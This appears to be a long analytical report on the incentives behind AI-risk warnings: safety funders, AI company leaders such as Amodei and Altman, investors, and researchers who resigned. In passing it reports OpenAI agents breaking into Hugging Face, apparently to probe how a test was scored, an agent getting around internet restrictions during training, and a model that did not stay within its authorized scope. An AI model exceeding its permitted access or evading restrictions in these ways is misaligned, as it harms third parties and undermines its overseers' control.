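| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose Project | Money that donors have publicly pledged |

Weiss-Blatt explained the first jump in a post on X. Her earlier summaries had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, so she added it. The institute received that sum from Buterin in cryptocurrency, valued at the time of the gift, and has kept part of it as an endowment. The other sums are what funders paid out, so the combined total exceeds what has been spent on warning about AI. If the institute later passed some of the gift on as grants, a careless count would also include that money twice.

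Another problem with the $2.9 billion figure is that it includes money donors are expected to commit in the future. Coefficient says it committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025 combined. Adding everything it expects to commit in 2026 would bring the total to more than $1.5 billion, nearly three times as much, and some of that was still a forecast in October. A commitment can also cover several years of work. Epoch's $68 million, for example, comes to about $23 million a year.

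Whether to include future money depends on the accusation. Money that nobody had yet received can't have paid for the warnings of 2023 or 2025, although the hope of receiving it might influence people now. Only past spending is relevant to Sacks's claim that donors manufactured public distrust. Projected commitments are more useful for assessing the worry that a few donors will dominate the field in 2027, and reporting them separately would be clearer.

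Estimates also depend on what counts as AI safety funding. Press.lv's *Кто платит за ИИ-панику в мире*, a Russian-language article on the November 2025 version of the map, gives about $780 million for Open Philanthropy and $117 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million. The map's later end date explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. One compiler may count a university program or a biosecurity project that another leaves out. Much of the money also pays for computing power and technical research rather than public communication.

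The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, uses the largest figures, $5.9 billion and $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *New York Post*'s account of them and calls it deceptive. By the *Post*'s account, only about $611 million of the $5.9 billion went to candidates, groups that hide their donors and AI safety organizations. The $37.8 billion exactly matches Transformer's estimate of what the Anthropic founders' pledges would be worth at the company's February 2026 valuation. If that is where the number came from, it includes money the founders may give to any charity they like, including ones that distribute malaria nets.

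### How the funders and their grantees reply

Defenders of the safety organizations point out that critics could draw these maps only because the grants are public. Weiss-Blatt used published data, and the Stanford Review found Encode's backers in Encode's own disclosures. Coefficient has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money in AI safety and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

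The field's disclosure is incomplete, though. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from employees of frontier labs. Epoch accepts money from large labs, while METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts none from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* criticizes SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk, for publishing no conflict-of-interest policy even though Tallinn is its main funder and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The article acknowledges that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly.

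Downgrades like those support a second reply, that grantees criticize companies in which their funders hold shares. ControlAI, a London campaign group, is a more striking case. It wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and advised on a similar American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026) presents it as suspicious that ControlAI's only publicly named funder is Tallinn. The article's author later corrected the claim in the title, because ControlAI was consulted on the Sanders bill but didn't draft it.

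Funding ControlAI would be a strange way for Tallinn to protect his Anthropic shares, since Anthropic's valuation presumably depends on the expectation that its models will keep improving. A critic could answer that a ban on future systems would protect today's leading companies from new challengers. That may be true, but investors who wanted to protect a lead would have safer options than a bill with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

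Coefficient's grantees also criticize their own side. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, has examined the foundation's ties to Anthropic at length. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules, for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to committees that spend on elections.

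That article also weakens a third reply, that opponents of regulation have more money and hide it better. Build American AI, which supports the light federal rules that OpenAI prefers, and Innovation Council Action, which backs the Trump administration's approach, don't have to name their donors either. But when Transformer published the article, Public First Action was the only one of the three channeling money into election committees. The companies' own political spending may well be larger overall, but groups on both sides keep their donors secret.

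In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published by Model Republic, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Model Republic asked in the headline whether the influencers were being paid. Similar wording suggests a common source but doesn't prove payment. In September 2026, Model Republic also analyzed who was amplifying attacks on safety advocates. Among those advocates, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation work with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence, according to TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* report.

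### Asking about funders by subpoena

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to several nonprofits that had opposed it, and asked about their funding. Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which claimed that OpenAI had strayed from its nonprofit mission. Other nonprofits had publicly opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch report from that October, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that he found it suspicious that so many groups had objected at the same time, and that he wanted to know who funded them and whether they had coordinated.

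Kwon's question was legitimate in principle. Musk owns a competing AI company, and if he had secretly paid the nonprofits, their objections would have been worth much less as independent opinions. But according to NBC News, cited in the same report, OpenAI sent Encode and six other nonprofits broad demands for their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. OpenAI also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, a California AI safety bill, though that support has no obvious connection to whether Musk was paying for the brief.

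A subpoena is also expensive to answer, and legal fees burden a small nonprofit far more than they burden OpenAI. Some critics will stay quiet if they expect to receive one. The expense would deter well-informed and poorly informed critics alike, so there would be less criticism, and it would be no more reliable. OpenAI could have publicly asked the groups whether they had taken money from Musk, and drawn its own conclusions if any refused to answer.

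### Redwood and the Hugging Face report

Critics of Redwood Research can point to its funding and its ties to Coefficient. Coefficient helped start the organization and granted it $36 million in November 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote the Hugging Face report with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the other group that OpenAI brought in, and Cotra used to work at Coefficient. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and its announcement mentions the investigation.

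A suspicious reader could add that Coefficient's main donors set aside a stake in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and that a damaging report might help their investment. But the investigators also had reasons to go easy on OpenAI, which controlled their access to the evidence and could decline to invite them again. The company presumably didn't choose people it expected to exaggerate. Since these interests could bias the report in different directions, it is more useful to examine the evidence for each finding.

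Readers don't need to trust Redwood to believe that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, even though admitting it hurt the company.

The investigators' numbers are harder to check, because an outsider would need the logs to recount them. The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI has the logs and had every reason to object if these figures were too high, so exaggeration seems unlikely. But if OpenAI handed over incomplete logs, the true figures could be higher, and on that point the reader must rely on OpenAI's honesty rather than Redwood's. The figure of 700 also depends on what the investigators counted as joining.

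The investigators' funding and background matter most when judging their account of the agents' motives. They thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, but this is an interpretation of the agents' messages. People who have spent years expecting AI systems to scheme might read those messages differently from people who haven't. Still, the investigators didn't make the more frightening claim that the agents wanted power or freedom. Quotations let readers judge for themselves only up to a point, because the investigators choose what to quote.

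OpenAI could let researchers who have never taken money from Coefficient check this finding by giving them a random sample of a few hundred messages, with any security secrets removed. They would classify the agents' apparent motives before seeing METR and Redwood's conclusions. If their answers roughly matched those conclusions, Redwood's grants would no longer be a good reason to doubt the finding. If not, both groups could use the messages to see where they disagreed.

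## Company leaders and investors: whether their warnings serve their interests

People who speak against their own interest earn trust for it only if listeners can see what they are giving up. Heads of AI companies who warn about AI often don't earn that trust, because many listeners think the warnings make them richer. Those listeners may be right, since a warning can attract investors and justify rules that burden competitors. But a warning can also scare off customers and provoke a ban, and one speech may have all of these effects.

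### The view that warnings pay

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses leading AI companies of spreading much of the hype about danger. He writes in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* that they want to make their technology "seem extraordinarily powerful", for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He also mentions the temptation to lobby for laws that "stymie competing products (such as open source)". So a company might warn of danger to impress customers and investors or to persuade politicians to pass a law.

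Sam Altman of OpenAI has accused Anthropic, a competitor, of using fear as marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, was dangerously good at hacking, and gave access only to selected organizations. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you are about to bomb them and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". In September OpenAI also released its own most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of users first, though Altman presumably did not see that as fear-based marketing.

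The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that some chief executives would profit from AI laws that created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open-source competition. He called them bootleggers, after the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and Bootleggers". Yandle had noticed that bans on Sunday liquor sales suited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor while the legal shops were shut. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and says he is both preacher and bootlegger.

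Yandle's story explains why a law can pass with support from people who don't care about its stated purpose, but it doesn't imply that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of AI. Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic wanted a single federal standard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added in a statement that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

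President Trump has asked when an industry's leaders ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. A company that asks for regulation may therefore expect it to put competitors out of business.

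Safety rules could favor large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to evaluate it. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that pace, the fee takes about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, but it would take 40% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million a year. That smaller company would need less evaluation, but its fee would have to be over 99% lower to take the same share of its revenue.

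All four accusers have interests too. Ng's company teaches people to use AI, Altman competes with Anthropic, and Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists. A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount these accusations as well.

### The view that warnings cost

Ng's letter contains some of the best evidence that frightening people is bad for business. He reports that local protests ended Google's plan for a data center in Indiana, and he expects public anger to lead to laws that hold AI back. He calls the companies' talk of danger a self-inflicted wound, but he also claims that they do it for publicity. Both can be true, because the company that gives the warning may get most of the benefit while the whole industry shares the harm. For example, a speech could win Anthropic a customer and also help stop a Google data center.

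Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March 2026, similarly distinguishes between audiences. Portraying AI as dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors and large business customers but is "a scary pitch to consumers". Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election and that they were divided about how to sound more hopeful.

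If the chief executives feared a ban and knew that warnings made one more likely, they had a reason to stop warning. They continued, which suggests that they either meant what they said or thought the fundraising was worth the risk. Axios quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who said on a call that the chief executives' motives included fundraising, justifying their existence and "a little part ego". Axios's examples were mostly about lost jobs and social disruption, so they are weaker evidence about warnings of extinction.

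How much a warning hurts a company also depends on what the company sells. Anthropic earns most of its income from businesses, which may like a supplier that worries about safety. OpenAI has far more to lose from a frightened public because ChatGPT is a consumer product. A warning about catastrophe from Altman therefore probably hurts OpenAI more than the same warning from Amodei hurts Anthropic, so listeners who give people credit for speaking against their own interests should give Altman slightly more.

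A slowdown long enough to hurt sales would be expensive for any lab. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on buying and leasing computing power, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within 12 months. The 12-month amount is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Savage Minds' *Anthropic's IPO*, written when the reported commitments were smaller, argues that they give the company a powerful incentive to oppose any pause. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a short pause. A halt of several years would leave it paying for chips it was not allowed to use to train larger models.

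### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 68 days later. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market debut on record. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

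Amodei's essay argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI models because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, outside evaluators would get access to each lab similar to that of an employee. Then labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei opposed a complete halt and wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

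Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls this a serious measure but points out that, although it lets others check what Anthropic does, it doesn't slow the company down. Anthropic did take some risk, because the evaluators could publish unfavorable findings and the company promised not to remove findings for being unfavorable.

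According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, none of the proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic, because its existing models are good enough for its business customers. The company might even benefit if the makers of cheaper open-source models also had to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more harmful, but notes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

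That is a fair comment on how much Amodei was willing to give up, but it doesn't show that he wrote the essay to sell shares. The essay could have lowered the price, and someone who only wanted a high price could have written about curing diseases instead. Before the listing, investors faced the possibility that Anthropic's bankers would cut the valuation or postpone the sale. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, said a broad fall in AI shares might force a serious rethink.

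Anthropic's listing price doesn't show whether Amodei's warnings served the company's interests. Prospective buyers had talked of a $2 trillion valuation in early October, but the company listed at about $1.5 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that buyers lowered their estimates after a briefing on Anthropic's finances and again after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) also mentions fears of a Democratic-led crackdown on AI. Amodei's warnings may have added to those fears, but nobody has separated their effect on the price from that of the other factors.

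The founders couldn't have profited from brief excitement about the company either, because most of their shares are locked up for as long as a year. They hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, and have pledged to give most of their equity away. The company itself benefited from a high price in November, because it received about $79.4 billion from the sale.

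### Warnings and the calendar

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, lists Anthropic's warnings beside its launches and financing. Clark co-wrote an article about AI building itself three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing in June. Amodei published an essay in September, ten days before the company released Claude Opus 5.5, and a second part eleven days after the listing. The blogger admits that he can't prove the timing was deliberate, but argues that the pattern is enough.

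A company that often launches products or raises money would issue many of its warnings near one of these events by chance. If Anthropic had a launch or financing event once a month, evenly spaced, a day chosen at random would have about a 69% chance of falling within ten days of one. To show that the company times its warnings to these events, a critic would have to count all its warnings, including those made at quiet times, and show that they fall closer to the events than chance would predict.

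Amodei was also warning about AI long before this listing. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that AI could be "misused on a grand scale" and asked for testing and auditing. This makes it less likely that he invented the danger for the share sale. But Anthropic was already raising money from investors in 2023, so his earlier warnings don't show what he would have said without a company to finance.

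### Six weeks in November

In the second part of his essay, published on November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches its makers' intentions) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, from thieves who could copy them and run the model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

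Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted this delay although its competitors did not. Google had not slowed down and had released four frontier models since mid-October, the last on November 18.

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date, so nobody can check whether it moved. Anthropic also released new versions of two models on November 9, so the delay didn't affect what it was selling that month. Protecting the weights from theft is also partly ordinary business sense, since they are the company's most valuable asset.

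The strongest evidence that the delay was real comes from the prospectus. Anthropic told prospective investors on October 26 that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, and that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Tech Trenches complains that the company presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. But disclosing the delay in the prospectus first helps Anthropic's case, because a false statement there could lead to a lawsuit and the news gave buyers a reason to pay less.

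The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay. It is hard to tell whether this means investors saw no sacrifice, because index funds had to buy the shares by the end of that day, and buyers who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, if Amodei's account is right. He wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months. This decision is closer to the costly display described earlier, in which a company withholds a finished model while competitors sell theirs. It was also the subject of Altman's bomb-shelter remark. He may be right that the restriction made Mythos famous, but a company that wanted only fame would have had little reason to maintain it for four months.

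Anthropic gave up less to the evaluators than the September announcement implied. METR worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29 and reported that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. That reason is understandable, but the labs already had it in September, when the announcement came out.

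### Who would have to slow down

Whether a proposed rule suggests regulatory capture depends partly on which companies it would bind. When Anthropic has a new model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches says the law he describes would cover only labs at or near the frontier. Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for smaller companies.

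Townhall estimates that competitors with open models are four months behind the leading labs. If a law made only the leaders wait three months before using each new model for research, those competitors could catch up, so a company that wanted to protect its lead would dislike the law. If the law covered the competitors too, everyone would wait and the leaders would stay ahead. Whether the law helps Anthropic or its close competitors therefore depends on where Congress sets the threshold for who must wait.

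Townhall argued in September that Amodei had said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits because liability grows with the damage a product does. Amodei answered in November that complying with AI rules should not protect companies from being sued, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Both positions would be expensive for Anthropic, so they count against the charge of regulatory capture.

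In private, Anthropic had lobbied for weaker regulation than it supported publicly. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill, leaked in October, that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, although Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said in June that any override should be "surgical". After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that provision. The draft also allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

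A draft written for congressional staff is probably a better guide to what a company wants than an essay written for the public. This draft suggests that Anthropic wanted fairly light rules. That makes Amodei's public alarm look less consistent, but it also weakens the claim that he is trying to use regulation to keep new competitors out, because that would require tougher rules.

Critics also object to his request for a waiver from antitrust law. Sacks wrote in September, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." But antitrust law does pose a real problem. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust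 Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest labs.

Both sides have a point, because an agreement to slow down for safety and an agreement to keep prices high can look the same on paper. A waiver that covered only the training of new models and let regulators attend the meetings would be harder to abuse. It would also answer Sacks's other suggestion, that labs worried about speed should slow down on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each lab might prefer a general slowdown but fall behind if it slows alone.

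### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI unilaterally paused training related to Astra for a little more than two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says it restarted that run on August 28, but The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* still described it as on hold in mid-September. If reporters who follow the company can't tell whether a run has restarted, the public can't easily verify that the company has made a sacrifice.

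In late September, Press Trust of India reported another pause after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. Reuters then reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Regulatory capture can't easily explain OpenAI's decisions to give up training time and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because they didn't bind any other company. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google released its new models while Astra was held back. OpenAI gave up sales that its competitors could try to win.

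But a company that didn't care about catastrophe might have done the same. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and one more incident could have brought lawsuits or a ban. Customers also don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so ordinary quality control could explain the shelving. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took its own test results seriously, but much weaker evidence that its leaders expect AI to threaten humanity.

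Altman also claimed credit for a decision that required him to give up little. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not list its shares that year and that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Hindustan Times* points out that OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

The table compares the main decisions. The entries under possible gains are partly inferences from each company's position.

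| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | What it may have gained | Were competitors bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos from general release, February to June | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Fame for the model; a name for caution | No |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 12 | Some privacy; possibly a higher listing price | Influence over future rules | Only by promise: OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators |
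| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced November 30 | At least six weeks | Better protection against theft; support for its proposed law | No |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | Weeks of work on its best models | Time to repair safeguards; less political pressure | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sales of a new model | Less risk of another incident | No |

Many people who worry about AI think the companies have given up far too little. On the eve of the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the second essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Six weeks is short by that standard,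 but it is still some evidence of Amodei's sincerity, since he can believe in the danger and be too optimistic about how quickly his company can fix it.

Amodei can't blame shareholders if Anthropic fails to do more, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes and ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

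### Investors who warn and investors who don't

Jaan Tallinn warns that AI may destroy humanity, funds research on the danger and owns part of Anthropic. Townhall considers such arrangements a scheme, because the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement that wants to regulate it. (Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which Townhall wrongly attributes to Dustin Moskovitz.) A simpler complaint is that Tallinn would sell his shares if he believed his own warnings.

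But a person can sincerely fear extinction from AI and still own AI shares. Suppose an Anthropic share will be worth $200 if AI goes well and nothing if it kills everyone. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 25% has no financial reason to sell the share and hold cash, because the cash would be just as useless if everyone died. However, someone who thinks that investing speeds up the danger has a moral reason not to do it.

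When Amodei's essay raised doubts about the listing, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital co-led Anthropic's latest private funding round, wrote that the market "knows how to price risk". The same reasoning undermines his claim. Share prices can reflect the risk of lawsuits, new laws or lost customers, but they can't reflect much of the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a correct bet. A high share price is therefore no evidence that Amodei's worst fears are mistaken.

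Leopold Aschenbrenner has bet more directly on his own forecasts. OpenAI fired him in 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and that the labs were guarding their secrets badly. He then started an investment firm with the same name. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion.

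His fund gives him a reason to tell people that AI will soon be powerful, because the shares he owns rise if they believe him. The fund also shows that he believes this himself, since he loses money if progress stalls. Neither point applies to his warnings about danger. Stricter security and government control of the labs could hurt some of the companies he might invest in, so he has less to gain from those warnings. A listener could reasonably discount his predictions about timing more than his warnings about danger.

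Andreessen holds AI shares and dismisses the risk. In his 2023 essay he argued that AI is not alive and has no wish to kill anyone. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backs many AI startups, which strict licensing would make less valuable. He has also said that Biden administration officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). If his account of those private meetings is accurate, he had good grounds to fear a cartel, which is a reason to oppose certain laws but does not show that AI is safe.

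Andreessen's firm has also invested in OpenAI, so he might gain from a cartel that included it. That makes his opposition slightly more credible, just as Amodei's support for liability makes him more credible. But overall, Andreessen's portfolio would benefit from light rules, which gives him a motive to call AI safe whether or not it is. Critics of the safety movement seldom discount his claims for that reason.

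### Company money in elections

Both camps now pay to influence elections. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes strict state AI laws and wants a single national framework, started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Meta set up its own committee to support industry-friendly candidates.

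Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. People who suspect regulatory capture would expect such a gift, and so would people who think Anthropic is sincerely worried. The amount doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because it was less than 0.1% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised from investors that month, and a company could easily spend that much on rules it expected to hurt its competitors.

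Anthropic's gift did have a political downside, since it put the company in open opposition to people close to the Trump administration. Giving to Leading the Future has less of a downside, because the administration also wants light rules. But Anthropic could withstand the hostility, and a reputation for standing up to the government might appeal to some of its customers.

Brockman's spending is harder to reconcile with what he says. On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay was published, he and Altman signed a statement in which OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the statement set no threshold and named nobody to enforce it. By then, Brockman had helped finance a committee that tried to defeat a politician who wrote an AI safety law. He may sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. Listeners can test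 this by checking whether the committee he funds supports candidates who would pass a strict federal law.

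## Employees who warn and employees who resign

The heads of AI companies can warn about AI and keep their jobs and shares. Some employees have warned about it and then left, and their admirers treat what they gave up as proof that they were sincere. That argument depends on what each person gave up, and news reports have often been imprecise about this.

### What the leavers gave up

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that he left specifically to speak freely about risk, and does not mention any pay or shares he gave up. Hinton was 75 and already among the best-known scientists in his field, so he had little to gain from more fame or a new job, and less to lose than a 30-year-old researcher. Leaving mainly made him more independent, because he no longer had to consider Google when he spoke.

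Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, took a clearer financial risk. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his equity. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back equity that anyone had already earned.

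OpenAI's reversal doesn't make his refusal less convincing, because when he refused, he expected to lose his shares. He could have kept them by leaving quietly, so he was risking them in order to speak. Most people who resign, by contrast, lose the same salary whether or not they explain why.

Other insiders thought speaking out was risky. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote in a 2024 letter that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. According to Engadget, they asked the companies to drop such terms, tolerate open criticism, set up an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and not retaliate against employees who used it.

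Jacob Coxon described his loss to Axios the day after he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that employees' first shares vest after six, so he left two months before he would have owned any. The shares he gave up are the best measure of his sacrifice, since anyone who quits a job gives up later pay. Mills doesn't say what they were worth.

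Other reports soon changed the story. Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is a point about his incentives. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* presented it as a principle, that he didn't want to make the company more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* said he had left Anthropic after three years, but that was his combined time at OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly all of it at OpenAI. Readers of that article would overestimate how long he had worked at Anthropic.

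Coxon's remark about having nothing to gain applied only to Anthropic, because he still held OpenAI shares. Those shares gave him a reason to keep quiet, but he accused both companies of recklessness. He was if anything harder on OpenAI, where he said many people had not absorbed what was at stake, which makes it less likely that he was trying to help OpenAI by hurting its competitor.

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google later that month. His team was developing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* quotes him as saying that "being paid handsomely to solve fun puzzles" had been a great perk. He did not present his resignation as a sacrifice. He said he had chosen the date long before because of a backpacking trip, and that it had nothing to do with the recent wave of resignations.

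Before he left Google DeepMind, O'Callahan (2025) wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity and that he considered resigning almost every day. He stayed at that point because he thought his work was far removed from making AI more capable. Coxon, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned, so outsiders can't check whether he held them earlier.

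The table also includes Mrinank Sharma and Josh Engels. Sharma ran Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026 and, according to the commentator Doyle, then announced that he planned to study for a poetry degree. Engels left Google DeepMind for METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Some entries in the table's last column are inferences.

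| Person | What they gave up or risked | What they kept or could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | A job late in a long career | Freedom to speak; he was already famous |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Equity he had already earned | A public role as a forecaster and critic |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Leadership of a research team | Little within AI |
| Engels, Google DeepMind, 2026 | A job he enjoyed; offers from two labs | A research job at a nonprofit |
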